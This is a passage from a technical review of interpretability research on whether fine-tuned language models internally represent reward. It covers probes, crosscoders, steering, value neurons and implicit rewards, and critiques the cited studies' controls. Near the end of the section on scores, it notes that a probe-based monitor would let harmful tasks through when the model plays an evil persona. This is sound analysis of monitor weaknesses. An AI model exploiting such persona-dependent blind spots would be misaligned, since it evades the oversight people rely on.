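This is close to how Marks and colleagues define learned feedback patterns, and it removes whatever fine-tuning left unchanged. But a probe trained on δ(x) may still read more than what fine-tuning taught.

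The difference in activations, δ(x), can still contain what the starting model already knew. Suppose fine-tuning only made every activation 1% larger. Then δ(x) = 0.01 · h_start(x), which contains everything the starting model represents about the text, at a smaller scale. A linear probe with weights a hundred times larger would predict toxicity from δ(x) as well as the original probe did from the starting model's activations. A fair control would be the difference produced by tuning a second copy of the starting model on the same pairs with randomly assigned labels. Any advantage over that control would have to come from the labels.

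Crosscoders look for differences between two models feature by feature. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations at once. Each feature has two decoder vectors, one for rebuilding the starting model's activations and one for the tuned model's. Sinha and colleagues compare the lengths of these vectors with

ρ = ‖w_tuned‖ / (‖w_start‖ + ‖w_tuned‖).

A feature that matters equally to both models has ρ = 0.5. A value near 0 means that only the starting model uses the feature, and a value near 1 means that only the tuned model does. For shared features, the angle between the two vectors shows whether the tuning changed the feature's direction.

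Sinha and colleagues use crosscoders to explain their probe results. They report that all six methods preserve most features, that DPO rotates many of them, that ORPO weakens them, and that KTO adds useful new ones. Their analysis gives this account little support, because in 17 of the 18 runs it counts a feature as specific to the tuned model if ρ is above 0.5, the value for a perfectly shared feature. If a feature's vector has length 1.00 in the base model and 1.02 in the tuned model, ρ is 0.505, and the feature would count as specific to the tuned model even though both models use it almost equally.

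The crosscoders also take their activations from the last token of the prompt, before either reply. They cover different layers for different methods, such as 10 to 12 for PPO on Llama and 23 to 25 for KTO. By the end of training, 94–97% of their features were inactive. Even in a well-trained crosscoder, the pressure to keep features sparse can create features that seem specific to one model but aren't, as Sinha and colleagues note from earlier work.

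### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report the clearest success in reading a change directly, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Some had learned false facts, for instance about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Others had learned to give risky financial advice, to keep a secret word in a guessing game, or, in one case, to love cats.

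The method doesn't need any of the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the differences in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a model's activations and records which tokens the model predicts. For the model fine-tuned on financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments". They also added the average differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the financial advice model produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

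To measure how informative the results were, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been tuned for. GPT-5 identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases when it could ask the models up to five questions, and in 82% when it could ask none. A version that could only chat with the models, without seeing the results, identified the purpose in 39% of cases with 50 questions.

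Minder and colleagues suspect that such readable traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, a model can lower its training loss by representing baking whatever the text. They tested this by replacing the tuned model's activations along the trace's direction with those of the starting model. The tuned models then predicted the fine-tuning data less well. Two of the three models also predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the trace were a bias that hurts prediction on other text.

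The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents already weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 could no longer reliably name even the broad topic. The models learned the false facts somewhat less well, which may explain part of the decline. Broad chat tuning left minimal traces or none.

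RLHF is much closer to broad chat tuning than to fine-tuning on documents about cakes. Its prompts cover many topics, linked by a preference for some replies over others. The 33 models also learned from example texts rather than preference pairs or rewards. An average difference can reveal the topic of such texts, but it is the same vector for every input at a given token position, so it can't rank two replies to the same prompt.

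## Does the model use the signal that the probe finds?

A probe might accurately read a feedback signal from a fine-tuned model's activations even if that signal has no effect on what the model writes. To find out whether the model uses the signal, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes. They can remove what the probe reads, which is called ablation, or add more of it, which is called steering.

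Steering has given the more striking results so far, as pushing activations along a probe's direction can almost completely control which of two tasks a model chooses. The evidence that models normally rely on such directions is much weaker, and no study seems to have shown that a model relies on a direction created by feedback training.

### Removing what the probe reads

A linear probe computes the weighted sum w·h, so subtracting the part of h that lies along w leaves the probe with nothing to read:

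h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

For example, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the sum w·h is 2, and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe's sum for h′ is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

After one direction is removed, a new probe can usually find the same property along another. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a probe, removed what it found, trained another probe on what remained, and continued until the newest probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to the last layer of BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

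| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
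| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last column shows why a control is necessary. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 585 directions does a lot of damage whatever information they contain. Only the gap between the last two columns is evidence that BERT uses the property.

The probes find phrase boundaries easily, since always guessing the most common label would be right only about 59% of the time. Yet BERT predicts words just as well without this information. This is the clearest case in the study of a property that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use, at least not after the last layer.

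Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt the model's performance. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they tested only six properties. With so few, a rank correlation must be close to 0.9 to be statistically significant.

Removal can also take out more information than the researcher intended. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct labels back as an extra input and retrained the part that predicts words. For the broad parts of speech, accuracy returned to 97.3%, so the lost labels were enough to explain the damage. For a sixth property, the grammatical relations between words, accuracy returned to only 73.8%, so the removal had evidently taken out other useful information too.

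### When removal changes nothing

If removing a direction has no effect in one setting, the model may still use the property in another. BERT's phrase boundaries are an example. The figures in the table are for words that BERT could see in its input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. This small effect suggests that a model can use a property in one setting but not in another. Similarly, a feedback signal might have no effect on easy replies and matter only when the choice between replies is close.

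Later layers can also rebuild information that was removed from an earlier layer. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so the later layers could recover the information from the nonlinear patterns that remain.

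A convincing test of whether the model uses the feedback signal would therefore remove the probe's directions at many layers, on prompts where the reward should matter, and compare the result with removing other, equally influential directions. Marks and colleagues switched off features that GPT-4 had judged relevant, rather than the direction their probe used.

### Why the best probe isn't the best lever

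Steering adds a multiple of a direction w to the activations, h′ = h + c·w, while the model generates text. If the output changes in the expected way, this shows that the direction can influence behaviour. The probe's weights are often a poor choice of direction, even though they are the obvious one.

Suppose the first number in an activation is the concept plus some noise, and the second number is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). Texts with and without the concept differ on average only in the first number, so the direction that changes the concept is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights also changes the second number, which does not depend on the concept.

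Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed the difference Δμ between the average activations of two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews. They then formed a range of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Σ describes how the activations vary within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that allows for this variation, as a good probe does. A very large λ gives the plain difference in averages. To keep the comparison fair, they let every direction change the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

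For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best closer to the difference in averages than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. If a probe for the feedback signal fails to steer a model, the researcher should therefore try the difference in averages before concluding that the model ignores the signal. (Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions with the formula above and caution that the results may not carry over exactly to trained probes.)

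Steering can also produce false positives. A large enough push can move the activations well outside their normal range, where the model may respond to a quantity that doesn't normally affect its behaviour. Researchers can guard against this by comparing the size of the push with how much the probe's score varies between ordinary texts.

### Steering a model's own choices

The strongest steering results come from studies of models' choices rather than people's preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, then used the choices to fit a number, called a utility, to each outcome. Their statistical model resembles Bradley-Terry but assumes normally distributed random errors. Larger models' choices fit a consistent set of utilities better. Linear probes trained to predict an outcome's utility from the model's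 activations also worked better on larger models.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained such a probe and then steered the model along it. They had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to carry out, with the pairs drawn from 6,000 tasks, and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of each task's prompt. The correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 on new tasks, and about 0.83 on tasks from a topic, such as maths, that they left out of the training data.

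To steer the model, Gilg and colleagues presented it with two tasks and pushed the activations on one task's tokens along the probe's direction and those on the other's in the opposite direction. With a push of 6% of the activations' average length, the model chose the task pushed along the probe's direction about 99% of the time it gave an answer. When they swapped the two pushes, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. Pushes of the same size along a random direction had no effect. They chose this range of push sizes after seeing the results, but that can hardly explain such a large effect.

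This control over the model's choices doesn't show that the model normally depends on the direction. Many directions could contribute to a choice, so removing one might change very little. Suppose the probe's direction is one of ten that each add 0.1 to one task's lead, for a total lead of 1.0. Removing it leaves a lead of 0.9 and the same choice, but a push along it that subtracts 5 from the lead changes the lead to −4 and reverses the choice.

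The steering effect also depends on the layer. Steering worked best at layer 23, but the probe generalised best at layer 32, where the steering effect had already faded. A researcher who steered only at the layer where the probe generalised best would have concluded that the direction has very little effect.

### Is it a preference or a description?

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe only recognises types of task that Gemma happens to favour, such as harmless ones. They used 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Under Gemma's default persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower on average. When the researchers prompted Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored them 1.15 points higher. A probe on a separate network that only encodes text scored the harmful tasks lower in both cases, so the reversal is hard to explain by the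 content of the tasks alone.

It's harder to say where this preference came from. Gilg and colleagues assume that post-training made the helpful assistant Gemma's default persona, but they didn't compare the direction with one from the pretrained model. Their utilities also summarise Gemma's choices rather than any reward it was trained on.

Successful steering doesn't settle whether the model uses the signal, because a model can acquire a steerable preference from ordinary text, without any reward. In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied phrases such as "men and women", which people usually say in one order. They trained probes on Qwen3-4B to predict how strongly written text favours one order, and steering along the probes' direction shifted the model's probabilities for the two orders.

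### Value and surprise

A more specific candidate for what a model might use is an estimate of value, which in reinforcement learning means the expected reward still to come. For a maths problem where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the value is the probability of reaching the correct answer.

An estimate of value should change as the answer takes shape. The temporal-difference error measures how much each step changes it:

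δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is any reward received at this step, V is the estimated value before and after the step, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose a model is solving an equation and V is 0.6. It then gets a sign wrong, and V falls to 0.2. No reward arrives until the end, so r = 0, and with γ = 1 the error is 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

If the final answer is wrong, the last error is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, because there is no next state. The two errors add up to −0.6, which is the final reward of 0 minus the original estimate of 0.6. If the model had corrected its mistake and got the right answer, the last error would have been +0.8 and the total +0.4. In general, the errors divide the difference between the final reward and the original estimate among the steps that caused it.

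### Finding value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, look for value estimates in models trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Their probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. It reads the activations of one layer at each token as the model writes its answer. Training minimises the probe's squared temporal-difference errors, which pushes each estimate towards the next one and the last estimate towards a value that reflects whether the answer was correct.

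The probe is large relative to its training data. The activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the models in the paper, have 3,584 numbers, so the probe's first layer alone has about 3.7 million weights. For the MATH500 benchmark, the probe is trained on 400 of the 500 problems, with one answer each.

Xu and colleagues test the probe on the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. They use AUROC to measure how well the predicted value separates problems that the model will solve from those it won't. They then rank the 3,584 numbers by the total size of the probe's weights on each, delete the lowest-ranked ones from the probe's input, and test the probe again without retraining it. The AUROC hardly falls even when they delete 99% of the numbers.

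They call the remaining numbers value neurons, which is slightly misleading because these are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons of an MLP layer. A second set predicts temporal-difference errors. They call these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that fire more when a reward is better than expected.

The value neurons predict success only modestly well, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length averages 0.62, and on Qwen3.5-0.8B it predicts success better than the value neurons do on both benchmarks. The models' stated confidence averages only 0.52. Xu and colleagues report the value neurons at whichever level of pruning worked best, which may slightly inflate their scores. With only 100 test problems from MATH500, an AUROC near 0.7 also has a margin of error of about 0.1.

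The estimates are better once the answer is complete. At the end of answers to another set of maths problems, the AUROC is mostly above 0.8.

### What happens when value neurons are set to zero

Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons, about 36 numbers per token, to zero in one layer at a time. Before this intervention, the reinforcement-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems.

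| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without as many random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

The effect is very large, and the control with random neurons shows that removing just any 36 neurons would not produce it. But the effect may be too large to support the claim that these neurons represent value. A model that had lost only its estimate of success should still be able to multiply, so an accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the intervention broke something more basic.

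The neurons may have unusually large activations. If an activation normally stays close to 20 and varies by about 1 from text to text, setting it to zero changes it by twenty times its normal variation. Every later layer then receives an input unlike any it received in training. Replacing the activation with its average would remove the information it carries about the particular text while keeping it at its usual level.

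Xu and colleagues address part of this concern with four further controls in layer 2, all based on known types of outlier in language models. The most damaging control zeroed "rogue dimensions", coordinates with such extreme values that they dominate comparisons between activations. This lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 points for zeroing the value neurons. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the losses were 2.4 and 16.0 points. Known types of outlier therefore don't fully explain the damage from zeroing the value neurons. However, these outliers tend to occupy only a few coordinates, so the tests may not have zeroed equal numbers of coordinates.

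To show that value in particular matters, one could train a probe of the same size to predict something irrelevant, such as the length of the question, and set its top 1% of neurons to zero. If accuracy collapsed again, the model probably needs the affected coordinates for almost everything. One could also check whether the model without value neurons still writes fluent text about other subjects.

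A study of value should above all look for changes in behaviour that depends on value. If a model uses an estimate of its own success, lowering the estimate might make it check its work or decline to answer, without making its arithmetic worse. Sadeghi and Becker found something like this when they steered three models toward a related concept, "unknown", while the models answered factual questions. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where they had been wrong and inconsistent, but only 2 to 5 points more often on confident mistakes. The steering rarely corrected an answer. This effect is much more specific than losing the ability to do maths, so it is better evidence that the models use the concept.

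Xu and colleagues have become more cautious. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that the neurons are vital for reasoning. In a later version, they describe the interventions as preliminary and list large activations and the stability of the probe as possible confounds. They also credit Nell Watson's independent, pre-registered replication with improving their understanding of the results. However, they still write in that version's conclusion that the interventions "confirm" a specific link to reward, which is a stronger claim than the published controls support.

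### Reward or confidence?

Even if the model uses value neurons, they may have little to do with reward training. On problems with a checkable answer, the expected reward equals the probability of being right. A model that had never received a reward could still represent how hard a question is, because knowing the difficulty helps it predict text. For example, exam solutions to hard problems read differently from solutions to easy ones.

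Xu and colleagues compared the pretrained Qwen-2.5-7B with two models trained from it with different reinforcement learning recipes. They trained a value probe on each model and measured how much the sets of neurons overlap, dividing the number of shared neurons by the number that appear in either set. For the top 1% of neurons, the pretrained model's overlap with the two tuned models is 0.283 and 0.290, while random sets would have an overlap of 0.005. Each set has about 36 neurons, so roughly 16 are shared.

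The overlap between the two tuned models is lower, at 0.236, or about 14 shared neurons. Both seem to have kept much of what was in the pretrained model and changed in different ways. If reinforcement learning had created a common set of value neurons, the tuned models should resemble each other more than they resemble the pretrained one.

It is unclear how much fine-tuning changed the selected neurons, because two probes trained on the same model may also select different neurons. Xu and colleagues found an overlap of more than 0.6 between neurons selected on two different datasets, but in a larger Qwen model. If the selection is as stable in the smaller model, fine-tuning did replace a fair number of the neurons. Measuring the overlap between the neurons selected by two probes trained on separate sets of answers from the same 7-billion-parameter model would provide the missing baseline.

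Models also have other ways to represent confidence. In 2024, Wu, Gurnee and colleagues described "entropy neurons", which affect how sure a model is of its next token without favouring any particular token. These neurons change the overall size of the residual stream, which the model's final normalisation step divides by. If this halves a two-logit lead between two candidate tokens, the first token's probability relative to the second falls from 88% to 73%. Confidence in the next token differs from confidence in a final answer, but both could help a value probe without any representation of reward.

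Separating reward from confidence requires training in which the two vary independently. A researcher could tune one copy of a model with two points for a correct algebra answer and one for a correct geometry answer, and tune another copy with the amounts swapped. At the same probability of success, the expected reward for an algebra problem would then be twice as high in the first copy as in the second. A probe trained on other topics, with its weights held fixed, should reflect this difference if it measures expected reward, but not if it measures confidence in being right.

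This would also bring the method closer to human preferences. Xu and colleagues have tested it on maths, science questions, coding and instruction-following, where a program can check the result. They have not tested it on open-ended writing, where answers are not simply right or wrong and where RLHF is used most.

### Scores that help even if the model ignores them

A hidden value estimate can be useful whether or not the model uses it. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduce SWIFT, which chooses among several answers that a model has written to the same question. Developers usually do this with a separate reward model that reads the text of each answer. SWIFT instead uses only linear layers to score the activations the model produced while writing. They report that SWIFT beats the reward models they compared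 it with and has less than 0.005% as many parameters.

Xu and colleagues use their dopamine neurons in a similar way. The model writes four candidates for each paragraph of a solution, and the probe picks the one to continue from. Across three models, this solves 72.3% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% when the candidate is picked at random.

In both cases the probe makes the choice, not the model. If anything, the improvement suggests that the model wasn't making full use of the information. That isn't necessarily a flaw, because some of the information exists only once the answer is finished and can no longer be changed.

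The value model in PPO, or critic, raises the same issue. PPO uses the critic's temporal-difference errors to determine which tokens to make more probable. The critic can be a separate network, as in Ouyang and colleagues' recipe, but some implementations attach a linear layer to the tuned model's final activations, which amounts to training a value probe alongside the model. Training can then change the activations so that value is easier to read from them.

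A later probe on such a model might be very accurate, but this would show only that the critic's training worked. The critic's output never feeds into the choice of the next token, and developers discard the critic when training ends. Testing whether the model has come to rely on the same activations would still require an intervention.

Developers who only want to select good answers or flag bad ones can reasonably ignore whether the model uses the signal, as long as new texts resemble the ones they tested the probe on. But what a probe's score means can change with the situation, as it did when Gemma played an evil character. A monitor that flagged tasks with low scores would have caught harmful tasks under the default persona and tended to let them through under the evil one.

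## Can the reward function be pinned down from a trained model?

The reward function can be only partly recovered from a trained model, because many different reward functions lead to the same tuned model. If training reached its optimum, the model's output probabilities show how much more reward one reply earns than another, but only when both answer the same prompt. Training a probe on preference pairs can't recover how rewards compare across prompts either.

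### The implicit reward

RLHF looks for the model π that earns the most reward after paying the penalty for drift. For a single prompt x, it maximises the average, over the replies y that π writes, of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Rafailov and colleagues derive the exact solution. Dividing by −β gives a quantity to minimise, the average of

log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β.

Now take each reply's probability under the starting model, multiply it by exp(r/β), and divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

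π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Written with π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The model π has no influence on Z(x), and the KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise. The best possible model is therefore π* itself. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

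The first term is the implicit reward, which anyone with both models can compute. The second term involves a sum over every possible reply, which is too long to compute, but the term is the same for all replies to a given prompt.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratios are 2.0 for reply A and −1.0 for reply B. Fine-tuning has then made A about 7.4 times as probable as before and B about 0.37 times as probable.

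- Implicit reward of A: 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2
- Implicit reward of B: 0.1 × (−1.0) = −0.1
- Probability that A is preferred: σ(0.2 + 0.1) = σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574

If the developers' real rewards were 5.2 and 4.9, the gap would still be 0.3, the probability would still be 0.574, and the tuned model would be the same. If A and B were the only possible replies, with starting probabilities of 9% and 91%, either pair of rewards would produce a model that writes A about two thirds of the time.

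Rafailov and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function in each such family can be written as β times a log-ratio. Choosing that function is only a convention for setting the zero point, like measuring height from sea level.

The derivation applies to PPO as well as DPO, since both have the same objective. An outsider who doesn't know β can still rank the replies, because β only rescales the rewards.

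### What stays undetermined

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of a reward function unlimited data could reveal. No method can distinguish two reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, so they looked for every change to a reward function that leaves the data unchanged.

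Adding a different constant to the reward for each prompt doesn't change the preferences within pairs, because the two replies in a pair share a prompt. In the setting of Skalse and colleagues, comparisons can have different starting points, so only one constant, shared by all of them, stays unknown. Asking people whether an answer about cooking is better than one about tax would therefore help in principle, though they might find it hard to answer consistently.

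Potential shaping can also move reward between the tokens of a reply. It assigns a number Φ to every unfinished text, sets Φ to zero for finished replies, and adds Φ(after) − Φ(before) to each token's reward. Suppose three tokens receive rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and Φ is 0 at the prompt, 0.5 after the first token and 0.9 after the second. The shaped rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which still add up to 1. Both versions lead to the same tuned model, so it is impossible to tell from the model which token originally received the reward.

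The reward also stays unknown for situations that a model never reaches. A language model can in principle reach any text, since it gives every token some probability, but one tuned on English prompts may never write a sentence of Welsh during training. The formula still returns an implicit reward for Welsh, but that number reflects how the weight changes happened to affect Welsh text, not what the feedback rewarded.

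The reward function is even harder to pin down when a model's actions have random results. Suppose a model calls a tool that works half the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as the reverse, so both lead to the same choices. If the tool later works 90% of the time, the averages become 0.9 and 0.1, and the two reward functions can favour opposite choices. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the inferred reward could be almost anything wherever a new environment behaves differently from the training environment.

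The drift penalty makes rewards easier to recover. Without it, the best model would write only the highest-scoring reply, so its outputs wouldn't show how the other replies rank. Some early algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour, including those that Ng and Russell developed in 2000, use data from a demonstrator that always chooses the best option. With the penalty, every reply keeps some probability, and the amount that probability changes reflects the size of the reward.

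Noisy labels help for a similar reason. If people always chose the better reply, their choices would show which reply had the higher reward but not how much higher it was. If they choose one reply over the other 57.4% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward gap of 0.3. But measuring that percentage takes many labels for the same pair, and preference datasets often have only one.

### When training stops short of the optimum

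The formula recovers the developers' reward only if tuning reached π*. Before the first training step, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero whatever the real reward is. If training stops when the log-ratios in the example have reached 1.0 and −0.5, the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.05, and the gap between them is half its true size. Some log-ratios may also change faster than others, which can put the replies in the wrong order. The PPO and SimPO models of Sinha and colleagues seem to have changed very little, so they may be close to the starting point.

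Even a partly trained model has an implicit reward, which is the reward for which that model would be optimal, but this may differ from the reward the developers used.

DPO can also exaggerate the gaps. Its loss, −log σ(gap), keeps falling as the gap grows, so training on a pair with a single label widens the gap without limit. The final gap depends partly on the learning rate and on when training stops.

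A reply can have a negative implicit reward even if the feedback didn't discourage it, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q∗*. Suppose the starting model writes two replies equally often and the tuned model writes them 90% and 10% of the time. The log-ratios of the tuned model's probabilities to the starting model's are 0.59 and −1.61, which average −0.51. The average over replies drawn from the starting model can never be positive.

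Developers often train the starting model on the preferred replies before running DPO, which makes those replies typical of the model's output. The average implicit reward of the preferred replies then has to fall during DPO. In the paper's experiment, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected replies fell, while the gap between them widened.

### What this means for a probe

A probe trained on preference pairs can learn to rank replies to the same prompt, but the zero point of its scores for each prompt comes from whatever else its weights pick up about that prompt.

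Suppose a probe scores two answers to a recipe question 3.1 and 2.6, and two answers to a legal question 0.4 and −0.2. The preference data can support the ranking within each question, but not the conclusion that the lower-scoring recipe answer is better than the higher-scoring legal answer. A monitor that flags every reply scoring below 1 would rely on such comparisons between questions.

Ratings on a fixed scale, or labels for right and wrong answers, give a probe a common zero point across prompts, but this zero point comes from the labels, and the tuned model may not encode it. Even when the reward in training was absolute, as in the sentiment task of Marks and colleagues, adding a constant to the reward for each prompt would leave the optimal model unchanged.

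Rafailov and colleagues interpret the missing term, β log Z(x), as a value estimate for the starting model. It is roughly the average reward of that model's replies to the prompt, with extra weight on the best ones. Xu and colleagues use value probes to look for a very similar quantity in the activations at the end of a question. Such a probe could therefore add information that the log-ratios leave out, if the model represents it.

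### Reading the reward token by token

*From r to Q∗* splits the implicit reward into one number per token. At the optimum,

β log[π*(token) / π_ref(token)] = r + V(next) − V(now),

where both probabilities depend on the text so far, and V is the value under the penalised objective. The right-hand side is the temporal-difference error from the previous section, with γ = 1. A token's log-ratio thus measures how much that token raised or lowered the expected reward. Researchers could check a probe for these errors against the log-ratios without any labels, as long as they have a model tuned with a drift penalty and its starting model.

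The paper tests the idea on Pythia 2.8B, tuned with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, the poster asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed the offer in the summary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The implicit reward was low at the false details and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging because DPO's labels apply only to whole summaries, but the paper presents it as a qualitative result from a few examples.

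A second experiment uses beam search to find better summaries. The search uses the tuned model's probabilities to keep several promising partial texts at each step. With five beams, the model's win rate against the preferred summaries in the dataset improved by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. Running the same search on the starting model would show how much of the improvement comes from preference tuning.

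The paper also proves that any language model's logits, the raw scores it converts to token probabilities, are an optimal value function for some reward. This would be true even of a network with random weights, so the existence of such a reward is no evidence that a model computes or pursues it.

The implicit reward may also generalise poorly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which only the output layer learns. In this case, the effect of one training reply on another reply's implicit reward includes a factor that compares their tokens. For two improbable tokens, this factor is close to 1 if they are the same and close to 0 if they differ. Rewarding "superb" might therefore barely raise the implicit reward of "excellent", although the two words mean nearly the same. A probe could generalise better if the model's activations for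 the two words are similar.

### A reward in every language model?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that ordinary next-token training already produces a general reward model. They prove that this "endogenous reward" is equivalent to one learned by offline inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a fixed set of examples of behaviour.

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations and that adding a token leads to exactly one next state. The second assumption is reasonable for text, but the first is hard to accept for pretraining data, which include angry forum posts as well as careful proofs.

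If Q is a token's logit and V(now) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all possible tokens, the endogenous reward at temperature 1 is

r = Q − V(next) = log π(token) + V(now) − V(next).

The last two terms are potential-based shaping, and their sum over a finished reply depends only on the prompt. The endogenous reward therefore ranks replies to the same prompt by their log-probability, so it measures how typical a reply is of the text the model learned from.

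*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) points out that using log-probabilities as rewards pushes a model toward the most predictable word every time. For example, if "good" has a probability of 40% and "luminous" 0.1%, their rewards are −0.9 and −6.9. The paper's remedy combines a specialist model, tuned on high-quality text from one field, with a generalist model.

*LC-ERD* (2026) claims that the endogenous reward has no remaining ambiguity because it is the smallest reward function that fits the data under a maximum-entropy assumption. But this is only a rule for choosing among the candidates, and developers have no particular reason to use the smallest reward function that would produce their model.

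The endogenous reward alone can't show what a model learned from feedback, because it also exists in models that have never received any. A natural fix is to subtract the starting model's log-probability from the tuned model's and multiply by β, which gives the implicit reward again.

Inverse reinforcement learning can also serve as a training method. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) add a temporal-difference term to the usual next-token loss when fine-tuning on example texts. They report that this makes training more complex but can improve performance and make outputs more diverse. The rewards they extract explain the example texts, not preference labels.

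### Inferring a reward from samples

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a known reward from tuned models. They used PPO to make Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters less toxic, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They then trained a new reward function to score the tuned model's replies above the starting model's. This function is a linear probe on the starting model's frozen activations.

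The recovered rewards classified toxic and non-toxic sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. They slightly outperformed the original reward, which is a warning sign because a faithful copy should reproduce the original's errors. Agreement with the original reward would therefore be a better test than agreement with toxicity labels.

It is also unclear how much the result depends on the tuned models. The method section describes pairs of replies from the two models, but the training details describe toxic and non-toxic sentences drawn from a pool of 1,500 in the Jigsaw dataset. If the reward function was trained on those labelled sentences, it could have learned to detect toxicity without the tuned model. Lee and colleagues' probe did this on an untuned GPT-2, so the same linear layer trained directly on toxicity labels is a necessary baseline.

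Joselowitz and colleagues tested the recovered rewards by using them to tune models again. The table shows the probability of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Before PPO | Original reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| Pythia-410m | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The recovered reward works about as well as the original, but any decent toxicity detector might too. For the larger model, the original reward barely reduced toxicity, so there was little effect to reproduce.

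After poor RLHF runs, accuracy fell to about 50% for the smaller model. Joselowitz and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can diagnose bad training. The scores suggest another explanation. The averages for the two groups of sentences were 406.15 and 407.34, with standard deviations of about 1. If the scores are roughly normal, a random sentence from the higher group would outscore one from the lower group about 80% of the time. The cut-off between "toxic" and "non-toxic" may simply have been in the wrong place. (The paper is inconsistent about which average belongs to which group, so the ranking could also be backwards.)

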